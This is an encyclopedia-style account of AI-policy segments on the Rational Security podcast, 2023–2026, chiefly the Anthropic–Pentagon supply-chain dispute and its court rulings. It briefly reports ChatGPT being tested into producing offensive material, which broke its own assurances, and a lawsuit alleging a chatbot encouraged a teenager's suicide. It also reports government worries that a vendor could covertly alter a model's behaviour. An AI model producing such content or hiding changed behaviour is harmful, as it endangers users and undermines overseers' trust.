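# Artificial intelligence policy on the Rational Security podcast

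## The show, its panel and the record it leaves

Rational Security is a weekly podcast in which a panel of lawyers, journalists and former officials discusses the week's national security news. Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, has produced the show since 2015, about five years after Lawfare itself began. The Lawfare Institute publishes Lawfare in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank where several of the podcast's regulars also hold posts. The show mostly covers wars, elections and court rulings, but the panel has returned repeatedly to artificial intelligence since early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2026 its topics included an AI company's lawsuit against the Pentagon and a researcher's public warning about the company he had just left.

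### How an episode runs

Lawfare's *Podcasts* page advertises a "lively and irreverent discussion of news, ideas, foreign policy, and law", with terrible segues and a good deal of pop culture. An episode usually has three segments, each on one news story and with a pun for a title. It closes with "object lessons", in which every speaker recommends or remarks on something, often a book or food.

The *Rational Security* edition of 18 June 2026 is typical. Anderson, Curlee and colleagues (2026) discussed a deal to end the war between the United States and Iran ("Fission Accomplished"), a government order against the AI company Anthropic ("Model Misbehavior") and the Director of National Intelligence's reversal on Havana Syndrome ("Bad Vibrations"). One panellist then praised his barbecue's temperature controller, and another praised her mug. The order against Anthropic concerned Claude Fable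 5, a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models of its time. The Commerce Department used export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods or technology abroad.

The catalogue site Play Podcasts listed 562 episodes of *Rational Security* by May 2026, with a median length of 58 minutes. The episodes of autumn 2026 ran longer, from a little over an hour to an hour and a half, but even in these a topic gets something like twenty minutes, shared among three to five people. AI is usually one topic among others or absent altogether. In the seven episodes from 19 February to 2 April 2026, two of the 21 segments concerned AI, both of them about Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. The proportion was the same in the seven episodes from 17 September to the eve of the November midterms, according to the notes on Lawfare's feed for the show.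 One segment was about the risk of catastrophe from AI, and the other was about AI-generated videos in a Russian influence campaign.

The panel occasionally devotes a whole episode to AI. One was the "Hi, Robot!" edition in May 2025, for which Lawfare billed two guests as its "AI-oriented" senior editors. The panel recorded another, the "Happy FrAIday" edition, on 26 June 2026 (Anderson, Frazier and colleagues, *Rational Security*, 2026).

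AI also comes up in the object lessons, where the tone is lighter and the speakers tend to talk about using the technology themselves. In March 2026 Benjamin Wittes, Lawfare's editor in chief, was "vibe-coding" the site's litigation tracker, meaning that he had an AI model write the software from plain-language requests. A month later Kevin Frazier, a Lawfare senior editor, applauded "boring AI", his term for new tools that ease old human problems. In September 2026 Natalie Orpett, the executive editor, described a heartwarming use she had found for AI, and Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst on the same panel, told a less uplifting AI story.

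### Hosts since 2015

The podcast has had three line-ups. Wittes and the journalist Shane Harris were hosts in the first, which ran from 2015 to the summer of 2021, well before ChatGPT was released.

The show relaunched on 8 September 2021 with a mock trial. *Rational Security 2.0* (Anderson, 2021) introduced Scott R. Anderson, Quinta Jurecic and Alan Z. Rozenshtein as the new hosts, who tried the "deposed" Wittes for the old regime. These three were the regular hosts when generative AI first became weekly news, and they stayed together for some weeks after the relaunch's second anniversary in September 2023. Rozenshtein then stepped back before Jurecic did. In Lawfare's *Latest in Rational Security*, an episode list from before the next change of hosts, Jurecic and Anderson host with a series of guests. One entry describes the pair as "reunited" with Rozenshtein, which implies that he no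 longer appeared every week. He therefore stopped being a regular host sometime between the autumn of 2023 and the late summer of 2024.

Jurecic's regular run ended on 12 September 2024, when *Rational Security* launched "RatSec 2.1", with Anderson as the one permanent host and different colleagues each week (Anderson, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). Former hosts have continued to appear. Wittes was on that first panel, and Rozenshtein was back as a guest by November 2024. Both Rozenshtein and Jurecic returned for the tenth-anniversary episode of 17 September 2025, which gathered four former co-hosts (Anderson, Harris and colleagues, 2025).

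Before the change in 2024, much the same people reacted to each AI development. Since then, the panel for an AI story has depended on who was free or who knew the subject, so a shift in tone from one month to the next may reflect only a change of guests.

### The main voices on AI

Anderson, the panel's constant member, is a lawyer who worked in the State Department's legal office and as legal adviser to the US embassy in Baghdad. He is now general counsel of the Lawfare Institute, a Lawfare senior editor and a senior fellow at Brookings. None of these posts is about AI. His nearest specialism is economic statecraft, which includes export controls on chips and models. He and Brandon Van Grack host "The Regulators", a series of interviews with officials who run programmes in that field. Lawfare co-sponsors the series with the law firm Morrison Foerster.

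Wittes and Anderson are senior fellows at Brookings, and Wittes has written several books. Jurecic is a staff writer at *The Atlantic* and was previously a Brookings fellow and Lawfare senior editor. Her object lesson at the show's tenth anniversary was *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's reported book about OpenAI.

Rozenshtein has the longest record on AI of the three 2021 hosts. He is a law professor at the University of Minnesota and a former lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division. His CV of 27 October 2024 lists "Artificial Intelligence and the Law" among his courses (Rozenshtein 2024). A grant recorded by the University of Minnesota paid for his time as a fellow and adviser at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, from August 2025 to January 2026. He has published on open-source AI and on the executive branch's use of AI. In February 2026 he analysed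 what the Defense Production Act would let the government do to Anthropic, and he has since gone to work for the company.

Frazier joined the panel on the first day of the 2024 format. He works at the University of Texas School of Law, where he was AI Innovation and Law Fellow in 2025 and, by the spring of 2026, director of the AI Innovation and Law Program. He also has a post at the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. Lawfare did not mention this post when it introduced him in July 2025. The earliest dated mention is from 23 January 2026, when Kraus, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) discussed a new Anthropic document on *Scaling Laws* and the introduction named Frazier as a senior fellow at the institute. He still held that title in the autumn. Listeners weighing his remarks on regulation would want to know about the post, but the notes to Rational Security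 rarely mention it.

Kate Klonick began appearing in the AI segments in 2026. She is a law professor at St. John's University, and Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* notes from that spring also list her as a fellow at Brookings. She and Molly Roberts are both Lawfare senior editors, and both were on the panel of 12 March 2026 that first discussed Anthropic's lawsuit. Roberts was also on the all-AI panel that June. She is easy to confuse with Molly Reynolds, a Brookings scholar of Congress and another frequent guest, and both appeared in an episode titled "Too Much Molly" in October 2026.

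### When Rozenshtein joined Anthropic

Several of the episodes most concerned with AI discuss Anthropic, so the date Rozenshtein joined the company affects how to judge his comments. Lawfare's website doesn't reliably show that date, because it prints each contributor's current biography on old pages as well as new ones. The page for the September 2025 anniversary episode lists Rozenshtein as a "Member of Technical Staff at Anthropic", a title that AI companies give to many kinds of researcher. The same biography appears on the page for the *Lawfare Live* discussion of 2 March 2026, in which Wittes and Rozenshtein (2026) examined the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. A reader who trusted the biography would conclude that an Anthropic employee had been explaining the company's legal position to the public.

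He was not yet one. Lawfare called him its research director in the text it wrote for the occasion, higher up on the same page. A few weeks earlier, at the start of an interview with Amanda Askell of Anthropic, he had introduced himself as a Minnesota professor and research director at Lawfare. That spring, the University of Minnesota Law School announced on its *Faculty News & Honors* page that he would be associate dean for research from July 2026. On 18 June, for the Rational Security episode on the order against Claude Fable 5, Lawfare again introduced him as its research director.

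LawAI's *Prof Alan Z. Rozenshtein* profile now lists him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff, on leave from Minnesota, and only a contributing editor at Lawfare. The University of Minnesota Law School reported on its news page that he had taken leave to join Anthropic's Rule of Law team. Matt Botvinick, a former Google DeepMind research director, came to lead work on AI and the rule of law at Anthropic's in-house institute, and this is presumably the same effort.

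He therefore seems to have joined some time after 18 June 2026. He spoke on the show up to and including June as an academic and a Lawfare editor. How long he and the company had been in talks before the move is not public, so it is unclear whether those talks had begun by the June episode. He does not appear on any Rational Security panel from early September to early November 2026. Harris, Jurecic and Wittes attended the 10 September reunion for the fifth anniversary of the 2021 relaunch, but he did not.

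### Scaling Laws, the sister podcast

Lawfare has a separate AI programme, Scaling Laws, a joint project with the University of Texas School of Law that Frazier and Rozenshtein (2025) announced in *Lawfare Presents* on 2 July 2025. The name is a machine-learning term for the regular way models improve as developers add data and computing power. The first episode covered the collapse of the "federal AI moratorium", a plan in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The dispute was about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

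The two podcasts share people but little else. On Scaling Laws, one or two hosts interview a guest who builds, studies or regulates AI, and the whole episode stays on that subject. On Rational Security, the speakers are mostly colleagues reacting to the news, and they may discuss an AI story between segments on a ceasefire and a Supreme Court ruling. Rational Security is therefore more useful for seeing which AI stories a group of national security generalists found important in a given week, while Scaling Laws is more likely to offer a worked-out position.

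Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast has also changed since Rozenshtein left for Anthropic. He and Frazier still appeared together on 19 June 2026, in a joint episode with two economists. In the nine most recent entries on the podcast's feed, which run from September to November 2026, Frazier leads every conversation, twice alongside New York Assemblymember Alex Bores, and Rozenshtein appears in none of them. Lawfare's general podcast page continued to list Rozenshtein as a host that November, so the site can be out of date.

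### What the show notes can establish

Lawfare offers transcripts for only some of its podcasts. For Rational Security, the written record is mostly the show notes, the summary that accompanies each episode. They are good evidence of when the episode came out, who was on it, how Lawfare described each person that week, and what the news looked like at the time. For example, the notes of 2 April 2026 record that one court had ruled for Anthropic and that a second ruling was still awaited, so Anderson, Bower and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Security*, could have known about the first ruling but not the second when they spoke.

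The show's notes rarely reveal what the panelists thought. Each segment's entry summarizes the story in a few sentences and ends with questions. The entry for the September 2026 segment "P(doom) and Gloom" ends with the question of whether the rest of us should be as worried as the people building these systems. ("P(doom)" is jargon for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity.) Four people discussed the question, but the notes don't include their answers. The wording of a question isn't a reliable clue to their views either. The June entry on Claude Fable 5 refers to the government's "increasingly adversarial relationship" with Anthropic, but the notes are unsigned, and a host may put a premise to the panel so that somebody will dispute it.

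The object lessons are a partial exception, because the notes record what each speaker chose. Jurecic's choice of *Empire of AI* shows that she thought the book worth reading, but not how far she agrees with Hao about OpenAI. The notes are also casual. In those for September 2024, Frazier recommends Neil Postman's "new book", *Amusing Ourselves to Death*, which came out in 1985. The word "new" may be a slip or a joke.

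A panellist's actual opinions have to be found elsewhere, in a transcript or an article under the person's own name. Rozenshtein and Frazier have plenty of both, because many Scaling Laws pages include transcripts and both men publish often. But an article may well be more guarded than what its author said on air the same week, because the author had time to reconsider.

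## From ChatGPT to chip exports: segments of 2023 to 2025

### 2023: ChatGPT, an executive order and OpenAI's board

In the segment "ChatOMG" in February 2023, the day after President Biden's second State of the Union address, the three hosts and Wittes discussed how revolutionary ChatGPT was and whether that was a good thing. Lawfare called all three of that week's topics "freak-outs". The other two were the address and a Chinese spy balloon.

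In ChatGPT's early days, Wittes interviewed it for Lawfare's *ChatGPT Tells All*. He asked about its pronouns, academic cheating and the experiments of Eve Gaumond, a scholar at the University of Montréal who had been trying to get it to write offensive material. Its replies included a near-promise that this would not happen again. Wittes then had Gaumond check, with test requests that included a poem called "She Was Smart for a Woman" and a speech by Heinrich Himmler about Jews. He evidently found ChatGPT interesting and did not trust its account of itself, but the interview doesn't show whether he thought it would change the world. By 2026 he was a keen user of a rival, Anthropic's Claude. Lawfare's notes for that May and June mention his glowing review of experiments with Claude, as well as RAGtime, a tool he built with its help for combing through large, messy datasets.

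"BrokenAI?", from around the start of November 2023, discussed the executive order on AI that Biden had signed on 30 October. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industrial mobilisation, to make developers tell the government when they trained very large models (above a threshold of 10^26 computing operations) and share the results of their safety tests. It also directed federal agencies to work on standards and guidance. Anderson and colleagues called the order a first step towards a real regulatory regime, and the panel discussed whether it was a responsible step or would restrict American AI development too much.

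Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The show devoted a segment to his first-day orders that week, with Wittes, Jurecic and Rozenshtein present, but Anderson and colleagues picked out the Paris climate agreement and the January 6 pardons as examples. Biden had also issued an order on building AI infrastructure in January 2025, which Trump replaced in July. The replacement kept the emphasis on faster permits and leasing federal land, according to Inside Government Contracts' *July 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (2025).

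The "We're Moving to Microsoft" edition of 30 November 2023 covered OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman. After most of the staff threatened to resign, the board reinstated Altman, who still runs the company, and most of the board's members then left. Anderson and colleagues said he had apparently been fired for not taking AI safety seriously enough, and they asked what the affair revealed about the industry. That explanation was common at the time but has not held up well. The board's public statement had accused Altman of not being consistently candid with it. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down and that worries about product safety were not the cause.

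Safety did divide OpenAI a few months later. On 30 May 2024, Anderson and colleagues discussed the resignation of much of its "superalignment" team, whose job had been to keep future AI systems from becoming a threat to humanity. They also discussed a roadmap for AI legislation from a bipartisan group of senators, and asked whether the senators were on the right track.

### 2024: California's safety bill and the wild-animal take

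The superalignment segment was called "The First Law of Robotics is Don't Talk About the Law of Robotics". The show used the same Isaac Asimov joke twice more that year, both times for SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models. According to Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*, the bill would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down completely, send the state attorney general a written safety and security protocol, and hire an outside auditor every year.

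The panel followed this bill more closely than any other AI legislation in 2024. On 13 June, Wittes joined the three hosts to discuss whether its restrictions might violate the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Anderson and colleagues filed that episode under cybersecurity and elections. On 22 August, when the bill was about to pass, Rozenshtein, Jurecic, Reynolds and Frazier went through its contents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it at the end of September, and the 10 October segment was about what the veto meant for the industry and for regulation. Anderson and colleagues noted that Newsom had endorsed the broader idea of action on AI safety, including at state level.

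In the veto message, which Lawfare published, he objected to the design of SB 1047, which he said ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large model performed them. Supporters could reply that the bill was right to focus on a model's size, since a very capable system may be dangerous in uses nobody has listed in advance.

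On a separate Lawfare podcast about the veto, with Rozenshtein and the policy writer Dean Ball, Frazier called the bill a "litmus test" for the AI safety community. He said that supporting it made someone part of the group, and that people who didn't could not expect a warm welcome. He was describing the bill's politics rather than judging its merits. Frazier was then co-director of the Center for Law and AI Risk and knew that community.

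California tried again a year later with SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It dropped SB 1047's requirements for a shutdown feature and an auditor. Newsom signed it, and on 1 October 2025 Anderson, Rozenshtein and Anna Bower discussed it in "Legal Code". They noted that industry leaders had supported the law or at least acquiesced in it. Industry leaders had not done the same for SB 1047. Three weeks later Rozenshtein and Frazier interviewed SB 53's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, for Lawfare's Scaling Laws and asked what he had learned from the first attempt.

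The third anniversary of the podcast's 2021 relaunch fell between the August and October segments on SB 1047. On 5 September 2024 Anderson, Jurecic and Rozenshtein, still billed as the co-hosts, pitched their "hottest takes" to Reynolds, Orpett and Lawfare's managing editor, Tyler McBrien, who acted as judges. One take was that people should treat AI systems "like the wild animals they are". Anderson and colleagues do not say in their summary who pitched it, what exactly it meant or how the judges ruled.

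A lawyer would probably hear it as a proposal about liability. The common law has long held the keeper of a wild animal strictly liable, meaning that he pays for the harm it does even if he was careful. If a man's tiger escapes and mauls a neighbour, he owes damages even if he locked and inspected its gate every morning. In many places, the owner of a dog with no history of biting would owe nothing unless he had been careless. Applied to AI, the rule would make a developer pay for the harm its model did, however thoroughly it had tested the model. Courts would not have to decide what careful AI development looks like, which even specialists disagree about. But developers would also pay for accidents they could not have prevented, and some might withhold useful systems as a result.

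The panel also discussed two shorter-lived product stories that summer. On 27 June it covered Apple's decision to withhold its new AI features from Europe, partly because of EU regulation. Apple released them on European iPhones the following spring. On 1 August Rozenshtein, Jurecic and Frazier discussed Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta let anyone download. Anderson and colleagues asked whether it was responsible to release such a powerful model openly.

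### Early 2025: DeepSeek and AI in federal agencies

Six months later, on 29 January 2025, the panel discussed DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of a downloadable model. Its announcement of comparable results at lower cost had just sent down the share prices of AI companies. *The Implications of DeepSeek* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributed the low cost figure to the company itself. Anderson and colleagues discussed the news alongside Project Stargate, which they described as a massive investment announced by the Trump administration, although the money was to come from OpenAI and its private partners, not the Treasury. Frazier, Eugenia Lostri and Peter Harrell, a former White House official who works on economics and national security, joined Anderson to consider how the United States should handle the competition.

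That April, the segment "Aye Aye Robot" in Lawfare's *"The More You DOGE" Edition* covered the use of AI in government decision-making. Its premise was that Biden and Trump had both wanted this, but that Biden had concentrated on guardrails and Trump was dismantling them. Frazier, Bower and McBrien discussed the risks and benefits with Anderson.

Trump did remove guardrails, but in July 2025 he also added one, signing an order to keep what he called "woke" AI out of federal contracts. The order barred the government from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", though Inside Government Contracts noted that it also called for hesitation about regulating models in the private market. A condition on federal contracts can still affect how a company designs the model it sells to everyone, because the government is, as Axios (2025) described it, the technology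 industry's biggest buyer. The push for adoption also continued. By December the secretary of defense had told staff, in a memorandum published by Lawfare, to start using the department's generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, immediately.

### "Hi, Robot!" and the chip trade

Rozenshtein and Frazier were Anderson's guests for the all-AI edition of 28 May 2025. The opening segment, "Oh Sure, Now He's Into Free Trade", was about the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days to control where the most advanced AI chips could go. Under the rule, close allies could buy almost freely, China and other adversaries could buy almost nothing, and most of the world, including the United Arab Emirates, faced limits on quantity. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, just before companies had to start complying. Anderson and his guests linked the repeal to a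 deal Trump had just signed with the Emirates to work towards sending advanced chips there.

The disagreement over this policy is mostly about what a refused customer does next. If the Emirates would otherwise buy from the Chinese company Huawei, American limits only give Huawei a market, and it is better for the Gulf's data centres to run on Nvidia hardware. If Huawei cannot make enough good chips, the limits keep scarce computing power in friendly hands. Chips sold to a third country may also end up in China, or Chinese companies may rent them where they are. In November 2025 the Commerce Department cleared the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top chips.

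In August 2025 Trump also let Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Fortune (2025) observed that this turned export controls into something like a bargaining chip, after two administrations had defended them as a way to slow a strategic rival. The payment also raised legal questions, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids charging a fee for a licence application. The government could argue that the companies agreed to pay, though a company that needs a licence is not well placed to refuse. Rozenshtein, Egan and colleagues (2025) discussed the deal's legality for Lawfare that month, with Harrell again among the guests.

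In December, Trump went further and approved sales to China of the H200, a considerably more powerful Nvidia chip. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) cited a person familiar with the deliberations, who said the security risk was considered lower because Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance. Officials had considered everything from a complete ban to flooding the Chinese market to overwhelm Huawei. The Washington Times (2025) reported that, on the day of the decision, the Justice Department announced arrests in a ring accused of smuggling the same chips to China.

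Rational Security took this up on 17 December in "Once You Pop, You Can't Stop", with Rozenshtein and the former Pentagon official Ariane Tabatabai. Anderson and colleagues suggested that the sales might either jump-start China's AI industry or make it reliant on American technology. A week earlier, ICAS (2025), a Washington institute that studies US-China relations, had noted reports that Beijing was thinking of restricting its own companies' access to the H200. Those reports gave reason to doubt that China would become reliant, since a government worried about dependence can limit its purchases.

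In November 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia amid allegations involving a suspected Chinese spy, and the company reinstated him less than two weeks later. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Curlee on a Lawfare podcast how advanced Nvidia chips had reached Chinese AI labs through Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the suspected spy had once run. They also discussed why the Commerce Department never cut off the flow. McGuire had already called in *The New York Times* for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to go. The 2025 segments were mostly about what the rules should be, but if chips were getting through on this route all along, enforcement deserved at least as much of the panel's time as the rules did.

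### The fight over state AI laws

The second topic on "Hi, Robot!" was a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, which House Republicans had put in a bill. There is a case for leaving the subject to Congress, because developers sell the same model in every state and a strict California law can in practice set the terms for the whole country. But the moratorium would have blocked laws such as SB 53 when Congress had no comparable rules to replace them. Anderson and colleagues weighed competition with China against the danger of shielding AI companies from accountability when they put the public at risk.

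The Senate removed the provision on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again at the end of the year, but ICAS reported in December that lawmakers had left preemption out of the annual defence bill. They also left out the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer their best products to American buyers before exporting them to China.

Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order in December 2025. The panel, again Anderson, Rozenshtein and Tabatabai, discussed it in "Lavatories of Democracy", a pun on Justice Louis Brandeis's description of the states as laboratories. They considered how effective the order would be and whether barring states from regulating AI was wise. A president cannot cancel a state law by signing an order, because preemption has to rest on the Constitution, an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. The order therefore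 works indirectly. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* described it as using federal funding and enforcement against state laws. For example, the order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and threatened some states with the loss of broadband money.

Those tools may still deter a legislature that is considering a bill, since a lawsuit is expensive even for a state that expects to win. They had less effect on laws already enacted, such as SB 53, which took effect on schedule in January 2026.

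### Character.AI and whether chatbot output is speech

In "Speechless", the last segment of "Hi, Robot!", Anderson, Rozenshtein and Frazier discussed a Florida case in which a mother sued Character.AI after her teenage son died by suicide following long conversations with a chatbot on its service. She alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him. The company asked the federal district court to dismiss the case, arguing partly that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but the judge refused.

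Anderson and colleagues reported a court's conclusion that AI output "was not itself protected speech", but the ruling was more tentative. The judge said she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech at that stage of the case, which left the company free to argue the point again with more evidence. The reasoning still annoyed free-speech advocates. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) quoted a sentence faulting the defendants for not explaining why "words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot), and called the result contrary to law and logic.

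Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech depends largely on whose rights are at stake. A chatbot has none, and no person chose the sentences that the teenager read, so it is hard to identify a speaker in the ordinary sense. People who favour protection can cite the rights of developers, who shape what a model will and won't produce, or of users, since American courts recognise a right to receive information as well as to express it. If courts accept either argument, a state that wants to regulate what chatbots tell people has to meet a demanding constitutional test. The show had discussed the same worry about SB 1047 in June 2024. Rozenshtein debated these questions at a conference with fellow law professors Chinny Sharma and Eugene Volokh, and Lawfare published the transcript.

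The Florida judge also let the mother's product-liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Such claims can resemble the rule about the tiger, because in many states the maker of a defective product owes damages without proof of carelessness. No jury decided these claims, because Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with the family in January 2026.

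## Government power over AI companies: segments of March to June 2026

In spring 2026, the show's AI segments turned from rules for the whole industry to the government's treatment of individual companies. The Defense Department dropped Anthropic as a supplier and tried to make its contractors do the same. The Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, and the Justice Department went to court to protect Elon Musk's xAI from an environmental lawsuit.

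### Anthropic's two refusals

Intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history, which neither side disputes, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

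In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude, and in January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, required similar wording in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He also offered to help the department switch suppliers.

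The Pentagon's spokesman agreed that the two uses would be unlawful, as Rozenshtein and Frazier (2026) noted on the day negotiations were due to end. The dispute was largely about who would decide. What a promise to obey the law requires changes when the law changes, and the department would usually interpret the law itself. A contract term would have given Anthropic a say, which officials found intolerable. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

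On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Both men gave the Pentagon up to six months to find a replacement. The war with Iran began within hours, while Claude was still running on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Duffy in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

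### The statutes and the arguments

The Pentagon used two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The secretary must consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, normally gives a supplier 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, but Hegseth invoked urgent national security grounds to exclude Anthropic at once (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

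Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a supplier challenges an exclusion under the 2018 act directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one before Lin in San Francisco. Duffy found no earlier public designation under § 3252 and only one public use of the 2018 act, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties.

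Michael set out the government's case in a four-page memorandum, writing that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He thought the company had become hostile during the negotiations, partly because it had taken the dispute to the press. The government later stopped relying on the danger of live interference and instead emphasised the risk that Anthropic might build its own moral and policy judgments into the next version of Claude without telling anyone. It also denied punishing speech. Its lawyers argued that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms silently.

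Anthropic answered that it could not access a model once the department had installed it. The model does not change until someone replaces it, and the department and its cloud providers test each replacement. The company also argued that Congress wrote these laws to stop saboteurs, and that a supplier that openly refuses a contract term is not a saboteur. It claimed that the government had violated the Constitution by retaliating against it for protected speech and by giving it no hearing.

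The worry about updates is partly justified. Nobody can yet tell from inspecting a large model everything it will do, and testers can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. But these limits apply to every company's models, so the government also needed a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular.

### What Wittes and Rozenshtein thought

Anderson, Roberts and colleagues (2026) discussed the dispute on 12 March in "MisAnthropic", a segment of *The "Stop Cap" Edition*. They asked what the Pentagon's grounds were and what the case might mean for the rest of the industry. Two former Rational Security hosts, Wittes and Rozenshtein (2026), had already given their views at length on 2 March in a transcribed conversation, *The Pentagon Designates Anthropic as a Supply Chain Risk*.

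Rozenshtein had not yet joined Anthropic, but according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, he filed a brief supporting the company in the D.C. Circuit on 13 March.

Wittes compared the designation to the administration's treatment of Harvard and several law firms, and thought people should be just as sceptical of it. He also pointed out that software always comes with the seller's terms. Rozenshtein agreed that such terms were normal. He thought Anthropic could insist on them, and the government could decline and buy elsewhere. He called it "completely insane" to treat Claude as indispensable, safe enough for a war, and too dangerous to tolerate at the same time.

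He was nevertheless "very sympathetic" to the principle that the military, rather than its contractors, should decide how to use its tools. He also thought the government would have had a fairly good legal case for using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, though he disliked the idea as policy. He preferred that Congress set the rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance, as did Duffy, who noted that Congress's main contribution by 27 February was a letter from four senators asking both sides to keep talking.

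OpenAI puzzled both men. It had signed its own Pentagon agreement as Anthropic's collapsed, and said it had secured the same protections. Rozenshtein thought the published clauses mostly restated existing law. Wittes suspected that OpenAI's lawyers knew this and had negotiated wording that let the company claim red lines it could not enforce. Neither could be sure, because OpenAI had not released the whole contract.

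Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to win in court and thought the White House might lose interest within a few months. He based the legal forecast mostly on § 3252 because he assumed that the government was not using the 2018 act, which requires notice, and that assumption turned out to be very important.

### Two courts, two answers

On 26 March Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic and left the department free to change suppliers lawfully.

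The government had already retreated from the ban on "any commercial activity" in Hegseth's post. The law firm Wiley reports in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* that the Justice Department conceded two points. Contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and the § 3252 designation did not even stop them from using it as a general tool to write software for a national security system.

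On 2 April, the panel discussed the ruling in "The X Post Facto Rule". Anderson, Bower and colleagues (2026) described an argument in Lin's courtroom over whether a post on X could be an official order. In August, she decided that it could. She held that Hegseth's post was a final agency action and that no statute gave him the power to order a boycott.

That was part of Lin's judgment of 27 August, which followed a hearing that Parloff (2026) live-blogged for Lawfare in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and misapplied § 3252. By then the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining justification was its distrust of the company. Lin doubted that the distrust was genuine. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael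 had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Officials were also talking to Anthropic about using Mythos, its most powerful model, in sensitive work. In the government's favour, Lin rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and found no final action by several agencies, including NASA.

The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, had refused on 8 April to pause the designation under the 2018 act, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war. But the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm and agreed to hear the case quickly, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The company estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 if all the government's measures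 took effect.

At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* described both as doubtful that a court could second-guess Hegseth. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticized Hegseth's decision. Rozenshtein had hoped the administration would lose interest, but the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in early June.

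The three judges split the same way on 25 September. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a security risk. The majority also rejected the free speech claim. *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), on Reason's legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives the reason in its headline, which attributes the designation to the company's refusal of contract terms, "Not Its Speech". Lin had concluded from much the same events that the speech was a substantial motive. The courts disagree partly about that, and partly about how far judges should trust a defense secretary's account of a risk they cannot easily measure.

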